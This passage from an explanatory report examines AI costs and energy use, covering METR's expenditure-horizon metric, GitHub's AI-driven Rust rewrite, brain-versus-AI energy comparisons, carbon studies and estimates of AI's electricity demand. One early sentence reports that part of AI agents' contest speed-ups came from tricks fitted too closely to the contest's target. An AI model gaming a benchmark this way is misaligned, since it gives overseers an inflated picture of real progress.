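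Experiments on the chips made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its setup wasted many of those experiments. But a cheaper setup would hardly change the result. Even if Opus 4.8 had made its 1.5% improvement for free, its expenditure horizon could have risen only to $3,750, which is what the same improvement costs when people make it.

The assumed human cost matters much more. If people could achieve 1% for $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall to $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. A tenfold change in the human estimate changes the result 120-fold, so any report of the dollar figure should include the assumed wage and hours.

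Here too, results of equal speed could differ in quality. The contest's maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth keeping. The rest included tricks too closely fitted to the contest's target. At $2,500 of human labour per 1% speed-up, the useful part of the Opus 4.8 result would have cost about $2,250, compared with a bill of $10,000 for the full run.

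Applied to AI research, this method predicts that agents will make the first cheap improvements and people will continue from there. The best horizon, $3,300, is far below the roughly $250,000 of human work that METR estimates went into the contest. If later agents beat people at every budget, the curves would no longer cross, and a forecaster could reasonably expect agents to take over this kind of work entirely.

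The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test left out models already released by then, such as Claude Opus 5, and newer ones have followed. According to the article, perhaps the biggest limitation is that the test didn't include people working with AI. METR expects such teams to do better than people or AI alone if people choose well when to use the agent, but in an earlier METR study, AI help made results worse.

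### GitHub's $120,000 rewrite

Companies also make cost claims about whole projects. In September 2026, Microsoft-owned GitHub described how it had used AI agents to rewrite the software behind its Copilot coding agent in Rust, another programming language. The rewrite produced more than 800,000 lines of code in about 14.5 weeks. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that it took about $120,000 in tokens and roughly three weeks of one engineer's time. The engineer, Stephen Toub, estimates that the job would once have taken a team a year or two.

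At METR's $150 an hour, three weeks of Toub's time adds $18,000, for a total of $138,000. The cost of the alternative is harder to estimate because it depends on the size of the team. Six engineers on $300,000 a year would cost $1.8 million for one year or $3.6 million for two, so the $138,000 is 4% to 8% of the cost of the team.

But Toub didn't work alone. GitHub promoted the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls this true only in a narrow sense. Teammates connected the new software to other programs and reviewed the work. If that took two of them the full 14.5 weeks, their time would cost $174,000, more than the tokens. That would bring the total to $312,000 and raise the cost ratio to between 9% and 17%. The rewrite would still be a bargain, but a headline giving only the token bill could leave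 out more than half the cost.

Checking the code took unusually little work for a project of this size. The old software served as a specification, as Engineer's Codex notes, and engineers could run its existing tests on the new code. Downie (2026) reports in *Making the migration affordable* that they made the change in 128 steps rather than all at once. Jovanović points out that no person read all 800,000 lines. The same ratio wouldn't apply to designing a new product, because reviewers would have no old version to compare against and so would have more to do.

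A token bill may also be an estimate at list price rather than an amount someone paid. Another project used Claude to rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, at an estimated cost of $165,000. Willison (2026) remarks that Bun's developer, who works at Anthropic, didn't have to pay for the tokens. The job used 5.9 billion fresh input tokens, 72 billion cached input tokens and 690 million output tokens. At $10, $1 and $50 per million respectively, these come to $165,500, so the estimate appears to be what an outside customer would have paid.

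The largest uncertainty in GitHub's comparison is what would have happened without AI. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) says in its summary that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". If so, GitHub would never have paid a team $1.8 million or more to do it, and the project saved no wages. GitHub spent $120,000 on tokens and got better software, while the rest of the team kept adding features. A forecast that counted every such project as a year or two of lost engineering jobs would include work nobody had planned to pay for.

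## Comparing AI energy with brains and people

People also compare the energy use of AI and human workers, usually in one of two ways. Both use roughly correct numbers but compare unlike things. Critics say the brain runs on 20 watts while AI needs a power station, and defenders reply that a human eats for 20 years before doing useful work.

### Twenty watts and a power station

An adult brain draws about 20 watts, a fifth of the body's total, according to *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* (2020). *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) contrasts this with the megawatts that the largest AI models draw during training and calls the gap "many orders of magnitude".

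This comparison measures the size of a service rather than its efficiency, because it ignores how much work gets done. Suppose a chatbot service answers a billion queries a day at 0.3 Wh each. It draws 12.5 megawatts on average, as much as 625,000 brains, but it also answers about 11,600 queries every second. The energy per answer, which does measure efficiency, equals what one brain uses in 54 seconds.

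The power draw of a model and a person can be compared when both work at the same speed. In the earlier example based on Microsoft's equation, a 300-token answer used 0.31 Wh, or 3.7 joules per token. At that rate, a model writing 300 words an hour, roughly an author's pace, would draw 0.4 watts. At 150 words a minute, ordinary speaking speed, it would draw about 12 watts. A reasoning model would draw more.

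A training run draws megawatts only until it ends. *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* accounts for this by comparing energy rather than power. It calculates that training BERT, an early language model, on 64 chips for 80 hours takes 1,000 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a brain for six years. But unlike a brain, which serves one person, a trained model can be copied by anyone. The paper also acknowledges that comparing a brain and a computer on the same task is much harder.

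Some figures that put AI's power use on the scale of a power station are estimates for simulating a brain. The website Geeks Around Globe says that copying every neuron and connection on a supercomputer would take 2.7 billion watts, which it compares to a nuclear plant. Chatbots don't simulate brains this way, so the figure can't show how much energy an answer takes.

The physicist Lawrence Krauss went further in 2015. He calculated that a computer with the capacity of the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, at least half of what humanity then used, and that computers would take about 120 years to match the brain's efficiency. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, replied that assuming a number of operations per second for the brain "will give you any answer you want". The estimates he lists run from 10^13 to 10^25. With the H100 figures used earlier (989 trillion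 operations per second at 1,050 watts), they give these results:

| Assumed operations per second | Power needed at full speed |
|---|---|
| 10^13, the lowest estimate | 11 watts |
| 10^18, the median of one collection | 1.1 megawatts |
| 4 × 10^20, implied by Krauss's figure | 425 megawatts |
| 10^25, the highest estimate | 10.6 terawatts |

The same chip could therefore need half a brain's power or more than Krauss's 10 terawatts.

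Sandberg also rejects the assumption that a machine needs as much energy as a person for the same mental task. Sorting a list of a thousand items takes a computer microseconds and a person about an hour, because the computer uses a much more direct method. Chip designers have reason to study the brain because it supports human thought on 20 watts, but that figure can't be used to work out how much energy an AI system needs for a particular job.

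### Altman's comparison

Sam Altman made the best-known version of the food comparison at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026), Anant Goenka of The Indian Express Group had mentioned claims that one ChatGPT query uses as much energy as several phone charges. A phone battery holds roughly 15 Wh, so a query at Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh would use about 2% of one charge.

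Altman accepted that AI's energy needs were a fair concern and called for a rapid move to nuclear, wind or solar power, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*. But he thought it unfair to compare the energy used to train a model with "how much it costs a human to do one inference query", in TechRadar's fuller quotation. Training a human, he said, takes 20 years of life and food, as well as the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. He proposed comparing the energy that a person and a trained model each use to answer a question, and said AI had "probably" already caught up on that basis.

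His objection is sound, because the energy for training is used once, not for every query. His own claim is easy to test for an ordinary reply. A brain running at 20 watts uses Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh in 61 seconds, and the 0.24 Wh that Elsworth and colleagues reported for Gemini in 43 seconds. A person writing 300 words an hour would need 45 minutes to write a 300-token reply, which is about 225 words. In that time the brain uses 15 Wh, about 44 times Altman's figure.

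Whether AI uses less energy than a brain depends on the task. Someone who can state a fact in five seconds uses about 0.03 Wh of brain energy, a twelfth of Altman's figure. The 33.8 Wh estimated for a long GPT-5 query equals 1.7 hours of brain power, and Hausfather's median coding session of 600 Wh equals 30 hours. AI would use less energy on these tasks only if a person needed longer than that. Epoch AI notes that over 90% of American AI users rely on free chatbots, which use little computing for "thinking". Altman is therefore probably right about most everyday requests for a few paragraphs of text.

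The brain also draws nearly as much power at rest. According to *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing*, intense concentration raises local consumption by less than 10%, which is under 2 watts even if the increase applies to the whole brain. Writing for 45 minutes would therefore add less than 1.5 Wh to the brain's resting use. ChatGPT still uses less for this reply, but its advantage shrinks from 44-fold to about fourfold at most.

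Many critics objected to the comparison itself. Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist at the software company Zoho, said he did not want to see technology equated with human beings. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman* reports that social media users called the remarks "dystopian", and it criticizes the industry for disclosing too little about its energy use. Futurism accused AI leaders of sounding contemptuous of humanity. Vembu's objection is moral, so energy measurements can't answer it. The complaint about disclosure applies directly to Altman's claim, because he never said what his 0.34 Wh figure covers and, as Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, he published it before OpenAI released GPT-5.

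### Twenty years of food

A diet of 2,000 kilocalories a day supplies 2.3 kilowatt-hours, an average of 97 watts. Over 20 years, that comes to about 17 megawatt-hours. The 100-gigawatt-hour training run in the earlier example would therefore use as much energy as about 5,900 people get from food between birth and age 20.

That makes training a model look vastly more energy-intensive than raising a person, but the model may serve hundreds of millions of people. A fairer comparison spreads each energy total over the work that follows. If a person works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years, the food eaten in their first 20 years adds about 210 Wh to each working hour, on top of the 97 Wh the body uses in that hour. In the earlier six-month example, training added 0.55 Wh to a query that took 0.3 Wh to answer. Including upbringing and training roughly triples both figures, so under these assumptions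 it barely changes the comparison.

Food and electricity are also different kinds of energy. The calories in a meal exclude the fuel used to grow, transport and cook it, while a data centre's metered electricity excludes the heat lost at the power station. Food is only a small part of the energy a child in a rich country uses. *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* (Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2024) puts an American's share of national energy use at 88,200 kilowatt-hours a year. Over 20 years that comes to about 1,760 megawatt-hours, more than 100 times the food energy. By this measure, the training run used as much energy as 57 American childhoods, instead of 5,900.

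Adding evolution to the human side makes the comparison less fair, because language models learn from text that people wrote and so depend on the same 100 billion ancestors. Children also need food whatever job they later do, so a company that uses a chatbot instead of hiring a graduate can't recover the 17 megawatt-hours the graduate consumed growing up. Altman's analogy supports treating training the same way for people and models, but it can't show whether using AI saves energy.

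### A page of text

Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) compared the carbon emissions of AI and people in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, and said they knew of no earlier comparison of this kind. They estimated that AI emitted 130 to 1,500 times less than people per page of text and 310 to 2,900 times less per image.

To estimate a human writer's emissions, the paper divides an average American's annual emissions of 15 tonnes of CO2e by the hours in a year, which gives 1.7 kg an hour. It assumes a writing speed of 300 words an hour, which a writers' magazine attributed to Mark Twain. A 250-word page then takes 50 minutes and accounts for about 1,400 g of CO2e. The same page written by a resident of India, with annual emissions of 1.9 tonnes, accounts for only 180 g. For illustrations, the paper divides a typical price of $200 by an hourly rate of $62.50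 to get 3.2 hours per image.

The paper estimates 2.2 g per query for ChatGPT. Training accounts for 1.84 g, assuming that OpenAI retrained the model every month and served ten million queries a day. The remaining 0.38 g comes from an informal online estimate. Dividing 1,400 g by 2.2 g gives about 640, but the paper says ChatGPT's impact is 1,100 times lower than an American writer's.

The human time needed to use ChatGPT matters much more than that discrepancy. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that a minute spent writing the prompt, plus a few seconds of waiting, accounts for 30 g of emissions by their own method, about 15 times the AI's. Including this time cuts the ratio from 640 to about 44, and adding ten minutes of checking would cut it to between 4 and 5. Tomlinson and colleagues left out revision because human drafts need it too, but a person who didn't write a page may need extra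 time to check its facts.

### How much of the writer to count

Ren and colleagues, who include three of the four authors of the earlier study, compared an American writing a 500-word page with Meta's Llama-3-70B. They estimated 19.5 Wh for the model and 850 Wh for the person, a ratio of 44. The human figure is the person's share of home electricity over the 100 minutes of writing. The table keeps their estimate for the model and changes only what counts as the person's energy:

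| Human energy counted | One hour | 500-word page | Ratio to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra brain energy for concentrating | under 2 Wh | under 3.3 Wh | under 0.2 |
| Whole brain | 20 Wh | 33 Wh | 1.7 |
| Whole body | 100 Wh | 167 Wh | 8.5 |
| Share of US home electricity | 510 Wh | 850 Wh | 44 |
| Share of all US energy use | 10,100 Wh | 16,800 Wh | 860 |

Switching from the brain's energy use to the person's share of national energy use multiplies the result by about 500 for the same writer and page. The brain figure suits comparisons of two thinking machines, and the body figure suits estimates of the food energy a person uses while working. The national figure covers all the energy a society uses per person, including for cars, heating and factories. It also counts the energy in fuel before power stations turn it into electricity, whereas the model's 19.5 Wh is electricity alone.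 If generating that electricity took 2.5 times as much fuel energy, the ratio of 860 would fall to about 340.

National averages mostly reflect wealth. Ren and colleagues put the ratio for an Indian writer at 3.4 instead of 44. They assume that writers in both countries take the same time to write the page, so the difference comes from how much electricity people use at home.

Their estimate for the model is probably too high. The two public tests described earlier found 0.04 Wh and 1.72 Wh per query for a model of the same size. The answers in those tests may have been shorter, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than tenfold. If the page took 1 Wh, every ratio in the table would be about 20 times higher.

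The carbon comparison counts more electricity for the human writer than the energy comparison does. Ren and colleagues assign the writer 800 g of carbon dioxide, based on emissions from all US electricity generation, which also supplies offices and factories. The 850 Wh of home electricity counted in the energy comparison would produce only about 330 g at the grid average they give, 390 g per kilowatt-hour. The carbon ratio would then be 22 instead of the published 53.

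Summaries of the study can also change its conditions. *LLM Harms* (2025), a review, describes a paper in the same journal, evidently this one, that "reconciles conflicting narratives". The review says AI's emissions per document can be about 100 times lower than a human's on low-carbon grids, and gives 500 tonnes of emissions for fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model. Ren and colleagues used the average American grid and gave no such figure for fine-tuning.

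### A model against programmers

Cheung, Kaul and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Comparative Analysis of Carbon Footprint in Manual vs. LLM-Assisted Code Development*. They compared GPT-4 with human programmers on 12 tasks from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. On average, the carbon footprint of the AI-assisted work was 33 times that of the human work.

The energy estimate for the human included only a laptop drawing 4 watts. The assumed figure for the AI was 11 Wh per query, including 8.8 Wh for a share of training. On these figures, one query used as much energy as running the laptop for 2 hours and 45 minutes.

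Unlike the two writing studies, this one counts failed attempts. The AI total includes up to eight queries per task and the work people did to repair the code, and GPT-4 failed to fully solve half the tasks. Eight queries use 88 Wh, as much as the laptop uses in 22 hours. If the model solved half its tasks on the first query and failed the rest after eight, it would use an average of 49.5 Wh per task but 99 Wh per solved task, nine times the energy of a single query.

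The 33-fold result depends heavily on what each side includes. Adding the body's 100 watts to the human side alone would multiply the human figure by 26 and lower the ratio to about 1.3. The AI figure would also rise if it included body power for the people who spent time repairing the AI's code. Leaving out training instead could lower the ratio to as little as 6.5.

Counting only the laptop's energy makes sense for a programmer who wants to know how using AI changes electricity use, because the programmer needs food either way. But that question is about marginal energy use, so the AI figure should leave out training. The study compares the person's marginal energy use with the model's average energy use, which includes training, and this makes AI look worse. It also tests a model released in 2023, so its result may not apply to today's coding agents.

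### Why the writer's footprint isn't saved

The writing studies have a more serious problem than their arithmetic, which is that they count emissions that using AI doesn't remove. The footprint they assign to 50 minutes of writing is a share of the emissions from a person's food, home heating and travel, which continue whether or not AI writes the page.

Suppose the American writer in Tomlinson and colleagues' example uses ChatGPT, finishes the page in six minutes and switches off the laptop. The table uses their figures for the person, the laptop and the query, and leaves out training.

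| Emissions over the same 50 minutes | Writes alone | Uses ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| The person's ordinary life | 1,400 g | 1,400 g |
| 75-watt laptop | 27 g | 3 g |
| ChatGPT query | none | 0.4 g |

The saving is about 23 g instead of nearly 1,400 g. With the 4-watt laptop that Cheung and colleagues assumed, it would be about 1 g. If the writer leaves the laptop on and starts another task, emissions rise by 0.4 g. Driving a petrol car little more than 100 metres in the freed time would cancel the 23 g saving. Tomlinson and colleagues concede that freed time may lead to new environmental harm, but they don't subtract any from the saving.

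Ren and colleagues defend counting a person's whole footprint. They argue that an employer effectively rents part of a person's life, that a salary pays for more than the calories used in typing, and that environmental accounts should follow the same principle. This is a coherent way to divide a country's existing emissions among the work its people do. But when a company stops paying a salary, it saves that money, while the former employee's emissions continue outside the company's account. The employee may consume less after losing income, but the company or its customers can spend the savings on other things that cause emissions.

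Ren and colleagues themselves think AI is unlikely to simply replace people, and they expect new combinations of human and AI work. If lower costs lead companies to order ten pages instead of one, total energy use could rise even though each page takes less energy.

AI can still reduce emissions if it changes what people do outside the task. An employee who no longer commutes may burn less petrol, and a company that needs fewer desks may heat a smaller office. A study could measure those savings by comparing fuel and electricity use before and after the change, then subtracting the energy the AI used.

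## From one query to national electricity demand

Debates about power grids and climate depend on totals. Many people estimate a total by multiplying a per-query figure by the number of queries. The full calculation is:

*total energy = number of queries × mean energy per query × allowance for spare capacity*

Several well-known totals use the wrong number somewhere in this formula. Even a correct total covers only the AI use that people count in queries.

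### A billion queries a day

Oviedo and colleagues modelled a service that answers a billion ordinary queries a day. Multiplying their median of 0.31 Wh per query by a billion gives 0.31 GWh a day, but they estimate a total of 0.73 GWh.

Part of the difference is the 31% allowance for what the single-query figure leaves out, which raises 0.31 GWh to 0.41 GWh. The allowance combines increases of 8% for quiet hours, 10% for network switches and 10% for spare servers, multiplied together.

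The rest of the difference arises because the mean energy per query is higher than the median. Dividing 0.73 GWh by 1.31 and by a billion queries gives a mean of about 0.56 Wh, 1.8 times the median. Much of this gap comes from answer length, because Oviedo and colleagues assume that most answers are short and a few are very long, with a median of 300 tokens and a mean of about 430.

They also modelled a service in which a tenth of the queries are long, with a median answer of 5,000 tokens.

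| A billion queries a day | Medians multiplied | Full model | Full model with expected efficiency gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ordinary | 0.31 GWh | 0.73 GWh | 0.33 GWh |
| One in ten long | 0.67 GWh | 1.7 GWh | 0.8 GWh |

The long queries use about 60% of the 1.7 GWh. They more than double the total but would hardly change the service's overall median.

Oviedo and colleagues conclude that even ten billion queries a day, about as many as the main search engines handle, would use only around 1.2 terawatt-hours (TWh; 1 TWh is 1,000 GWh) a year. That number matches the 0.33 GWh scenario, which assumes efficiency gains and no extra long queries. Without those gains, ten billion ordinary queries a day would use 2.7 TWh a year, or 6.2 TWh if a tenth were long. Even 6.2 TWh is only about a seventh of Google's electricity use in 2025, so Oviedo and colleagues are probably right that chat is a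 manageable load, but 1.2 TWh is an optimistic estimate.

### The claim about 35,000 homes

Jegham and colleagues write in their abstract that a 0.42 Wh query, scaled to 700 million a day, uses as much electricity in a year as 35,000 American homes. But multiplying those figures over a year gives 107 GWh, enough for about 9,900 homes at the study's own figure of 10,791 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per home.

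MIT Technology Review got a similar answer from almost the same calculation. Masley's *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment* quotes its estimate that a billion messages a day at 0.3 Wh each use 109 GWh a year, enough to power 10,400 homes.

The body of the study gives the missing steps. Jegham and colleagues start from 700 million queries a day to GPT-4o, then assume that use grew by 20% a month until May 2025 and more slowly after that. This gives 772 billion queries for the year, or an average of 2.1 billion a day. They also assume that one query in five is of medium length and uses about 1.2 Wh.

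| Queries counted | Energy in a year | American homes |
|---|---|---|
| 700 million short queries a day | 107 GWh | 9,900 |
| 772 billion short queries | 324 GWh | 30,000 |
| 772 billion queries, one in five medium-length | 447 GWh | 41,400 |

35,000 homes use 378 GWh, slightly below the study's published range of 392 to 463 GWh. Most of the difference between 9,900 and 35,000 homes comes from the assumed growth. At 700 million queries a day, no mix of short and medium queries could use as much electricity as 35,000 homes, because the mean would have to be 1.48 Wh, more than a medium query uses.

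The total follows from the study's assumptions, and the abstract therefore misdescribes it. But the growth assumption is generous. It implies that GPT-4o alone answered roughly 2.8 billion queries a day from June to December, while all of ChatGPT handled about 2.5 billion a day in July. OpenAI also released GPT-5 that year.

A simpler calculation gives almost the same total. In June 2026, UNU-INWEH (2026), a United Nations University institute, published a report on AI's environmental impact. According to Changing Times' *UN University researchers urge action to combat the environmental impacts of AI*, the report multiplies 2.5 billion ChatGPT prompts a day by 0.42 Wh per prompt to get 383 GWh a year. That would supply about 35,500 homes.

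Another estimate for ChatGPT is nearly 60 times higher. *ChatGPT’s 900 million weekly users handle billions of daily queries* (Panda, 2026) reports an estimate by the financial site BestBrokers that ChatGPT uses 22,150 GWh a year to answer 1.17 trillion prompts. That works out to 18.9 Wh per prompt, slightly more than the 17.15 Wh that Jegham and colleagues estimated for a medium-length GPT-5 query with high reasoning. The total would make sense only if nearly every prompt were that demanding. At 0.42 Wh each, the same prompts would use about 490 GWh.

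### Counting chips instead of queries

Multiplying the number of queries by the energy per query gives a bottom-up estimate. A top-down estimate starts with the number of chips a company has installed, the power supply of its sites or its electricity bills. It includes long queries, failed attempts, experiments and idle machines without anyone having to list them, but it can't show how much energy each of these uses.

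Masley estimates a ceiling on the energy of a ChatGPT prompt from the top down. He supposes that Microsoft and OpenAI have the equivalent of 800,000 H100 chips, that each draws 700 watts, and that all of them answer ChatGPT prompts day and night. The chips would then use 13.4 GWh a day, or 13.4 Wh per prompt at a billion prompts a day. The 700 watts covers only the chip, and Epoch AI assumes 1,500 watts once the chip's share of the server and building is included, which raises the ceiling to 28.8 Wh. Both ceilings are far above 0.3 Wh because they count the energy the chips use for other work as if it went to ChatGPT.

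The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. Estimates of AI's share vary widely (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data*, 2026) because operators publish little about what their machines are doing, many services mix AI with other software, and researchers define AI differently.

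Some writers attribute all data-centre electricity use to AI. UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), a press release about the UN University report, gives a projection of 945 TWh in 2030 for the data centres "powering artificial intelligence" and calls this AI's power use. But the IEA's main projection for all data centres is about 1,000 TWh, according to Rottenberg and colleagues, so the 945 TWh almost certainly includes ordinary websites, storage and video streaming. PBS News' *Energy, water use and pollution of AI and data centers* (2026) more accurately says that data centres would rank sixth among countries in power use in 2030.

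Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* reports that the IEA expects AI servers to account for almost half of the growth in data centre electricity consumption between 2024 and 2030. If total consumption rises from 415 to 945 TWh, AI servers would add about 265 TWh, which is about six times Google's present electricity use.

### Where the gigawatts go

AI computing used tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, comparable to New York state's peak demand, according to Ostrovsky at Epoch AI. Chat queries at 0.3 Wh each, 2.5 billion a day, would need an average of only 31 megawatts. Ten billion queries a day, a tenth of them long, would need about 0.7 gigawatts, based on Oviedo and colleagues' figures. If "tens of gigawatts" means at least 20, even the second scenario would account for less than 4% of the power used by AI computing.

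Research and training probably account for a large part of the rest. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing evenly between research and inference in 2025. If all AI companies did the same, research would take 10 of those 20 gigawatts. But other sources give inference a much larger share. Rottenberg and colleagues cite a 2022 breakdown from Facebook of 70% for inference, 20% for training and 10% for experiments. Brookings cites estimates of 80% to 90% for inference. Facebook's figure includes systems that choose which posts and advertisements to show, so it can't be applied directly to a company like OpenAI.

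Rottenberg and colleagues also argue that inference soon overtakes training in electricity use. At 0.3 Wh each, 2.5 billion ChatGPT queries a day use 750 megawatt-hours, so ten days of queries use more electricity than the estimated 7,200 megawatt-hours that trained GPT-4. Matching a 100 gigawatt-hour training run, like the one in the earlier example, would take 133 days, and longer if the comparison included electricity used for research.

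Agents run much more inference per user than chat does. Hausfather's median coding session used 600 Wh, as much energy as 2,000 chat queries at 0.3 Wh each. Ten million such sessions a day would draw an average of 0.25 gigawatts, eight times as much as 2.5 billion chat queries a day.

Generating video may also use a lot of electricity, but estimates differ widely. MIT Technology Review found that an open model used 3.4 million joules, or 944 Wh, to make a five-second clip. Masley says many readers told him they doubted the figure was that high. Rottenberg and colleagues quote an IEA figure of about 115 Wh for a six-second clip with half as many frames per second. A hundred million clips a day would draw an average of about 0.5 gigawatts at the lower figure and 3.9 gigawatts at the higher one.

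People never see many of the other uses. Opening an app can trigger a model that recommends products, and companies can run models on their own documents overnight. No public data break down the world's AI electricity use by purpose, so nobody can check how much of the gap each use accounts for. Some of the gap may not be real consumption, because a top-down estimate that assumes chips run near full power will be too high if many of them are idle.

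### Google's record year

Google is the clearest case of energy per query falling while total electricity use rises. On its sustainability page, Google promotes the 33-fold fall in energy per median Gemini prompt but doesn't give its total electricity use. It discloses the total elsewhere, and Brandt, its chief sustainability officer, describes the 37% rise in 2025 as the largest load growth in the company's history.

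Joshi puts the increase in Google's electricity use at 12 TWh, from 31 to 43 TWh. New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* (2026) attributes more than 42 TWh of the 43.6 TWh total to data centres, 11.8 TWh more than the year before. Google's demand was about 3.5 times its 2019 level, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026), which also reports that the company's greenhouse gas emissions rose by 18%, mostly because of the manufacture of AI hardware. A per-prompt electricity figure doesn't cover that manufacturing.

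Energy per prompt could fall while Google's total electricity use rose because text prompts are a small part of what its data centres do. At the median of 0.24 Wh each, the extra 11.8 TWh would power about 135 billion prompts a day, or 16 for every person on Earth. Even if the mean were five times the median, it would power 27 billion a day. Ordinary Gemini chats therefore use too little electricity for their growth to explain the increase or for efficiency gains to reverse it.

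The efficiency gain is still worth having. A billion prompts a day would use 2.9 TWh a year at the 2024 figure of 7.91 Wh per prompt, but 0.09 TWh at 0.24 Wh. Citing the gain is misleading only when the question is about Google's total consumption.

Joshi makes a smaller mistake in the opposite direction when he says the increase "almost certainly" reflects generative AI. He is probably right about the main cause, since Google links its growth to AI infrastructure. But the total also covers search, YouTube and cloud customers, and it doesn't show how much of the 12 TWh went to generative AI.

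Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh per ChatGPT query drew similar objections. The Decoder's *A single ChatGPT query uses as much energy as a Google search* points out that he left out how many requests people now make and that newer reasoning models and agents need more computing. ITPro's *Google boasts that a single Gemini prompt uses roughly the same energy* misreports his figure as 0.034 Wh, which is ten times too low. At 2.5 billion queries a day, that error would lower the estimate of annual electricity use from 310 GWh to 31 GWh.

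### The long life of 3 Wh

People have kept using de Vries's high 2023 estimate of 2.9 Wh per query for even longer, often rounding it to 3 Wh and comparing it with 0.3 Wh for a Google search. Multiplying it by today's traffic assumes that the service hasn't changed since 2023.

The Brookings article on energy and AI regulation says an advanced query used 2.9 Wh in 2024, then says newer measurements suggest that the median has fallen to between 0.24 and 0.3 Wh. Giving both figures is better than quoting only the old one. But 2.9 Wh was never a measurement, and the change is mostly a corrected assumption about answer length. A policymaker who reads it as a tenfold efficiency gain might expect a similar gain soon.

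In March 2026, Panda's article repeated the claim that a ChatGPT query uses at least ten times as much energy as a Google search. The UN University report followed in June. According to Changing Times, it uses 0.42 Wh for a ChatGPT prompt but says that an AI-enhanced search takes up to 3 Wh, compared with 0.3 Wh for a conventional one. An AI search could use more energy than a short chat because it may have to read several web pages, but the 3 Wh and 0.3 Wh figures are the same as in the old comparison.

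Google's total electricity use provides a check on the 3 Wh figure. According to the UN report, Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year. At 3 Wh each, they would use 15 TWh, more than a third of all the electricity Google consumed in 2025. At 0.42 Wh each, they would use 2.1 TWh. The higher total isn't impossible, but it would exceed the entire record increase in Google's electricity use that year.

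Global Footprint Network's *Digging Deeper* (August 2026) explains how the environmental organisation used chatbots to estimate the energy of its own AI use. It warns that the estimates may be too low because de Vries's paper suggests consumption could be ten times higher. The warning remains even though the same document includes a chatbot's answer that explains why the 2.9 Wh estimate was so high, recommends 0.3 to 0.7 Wh for an ordinary query and advises against using the old figure.

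Oviedo and colleagues treat such figures as part of a longer history of alarming forecasts. One forecast in 1999 was that the internet could use half of America's electricity by 2010, but data centres reached only about 2%. Another, in 2015, was that data centres would use 8,000 TWh in 2030, about ten times what Oviedo and colleagues say researchers now expect. Both forecasts underestimated gains in efficiency.

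These failures are a good reason to distrust anyone who multiplies a single old figure by a growing number of users, but they are weaker evidence that growth will stay modest this time. Ostrovsky says the power needed by data centres has been roughly doubling every year, and Google's demand rose by 27% in 2024 and 37% in 2025. Those increases already account for efficiency gains.

### Matching the number to the decision

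A per-query figure is useful to someone deciding how to use a chatbot. Rottenberg and colleagues estimate that a day of basic use, such as a few emails and article summaries, takes a few tens of watt-hours. Belgium uses about 19 kWh of electricity per person per day. They conclude that giving up basic AI use would save much less electricity than driving an electric car less often. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* compares ten simple questions with about ten seconds of microwaving.

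Separate figures for each kind of use also show which uses to cut to save energy. MIT Technology Review described someone who uses 2.9 kWh by asking a model 15 questions, making ten images and generating three short videos. Masley calculated that the questions took 29 Wh, the images 12 Wh and the videos 2,832 Wh. The videos accounted for 98% of the energy, but a reader who saw only the total might have given up the questions instead.

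Masley accepts that AI will become a very large load on the grid, and he wants stricter regulation of AI companies. He argues only that individual chatbot users shouldn't feel guilty. This is consistent with alarm about data centres, because personal chat is a small part of what they do.

Grid planners need totals for particular places and times. Ostrovsky expects the first phase of a new Meta data centre to open by early 2028 with a capacity of 1.7 gigawatts, about as much as Seattle uses at its peak. A utility has to supply that site however much energy each query uses. Because data centres are clustered, they can take a large share of one grid's electricity even if they use a small share of the world's. Rottenberg and colleagues note that almost half of America's data centre capacity is in five regions and that data centres use about 20% of Ireland's electricity.

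Even an annual total doesn't show how much electricity data centres use when the grid is short of power. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid could free 76 gigawatts of capacity if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, equivalent to about 22 hours of full shutdown, and made those cuts at times of peak demand. The same cut spread evenly over the year would free almost no capacity.

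The effect on prices depends on who pays for new power stations and lines. In mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, wholesale electricity prices rose 76% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centre construction, though some observers blame poor forecasts by the grid operator. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that growth in state-level demand was associated with lower average retail prices. This can happen when a utility has spare capacity and spreads its fixed costs over more sales.

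Emissions are the total that matters for climate policy. Data centres account for less than 1% of global carbon dioxide emissions, and AI accounts for only part of that, according to the IEA report that Ostrovsky cites. Rottenberg and colleagues report an IEA projection that data centre emissions will roughly double to 320 million tonnes by 2030, or about 1% of the world's total.

Jegham and colleagues propose that governments encourage limits on the energy, water and carbon of each inference. Such limits could push providers to retire inefficient servers, but they wouldn't limit total consumption, because a company could stay within them while answering ten times as many queries. A provider could also split a long agent job into hundreds of short model calls that each met the limit. A rule on a data center's power use or fuel would be a more direct way to protect a grid or reduce emissions.

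### How cheaper queries can raise total use

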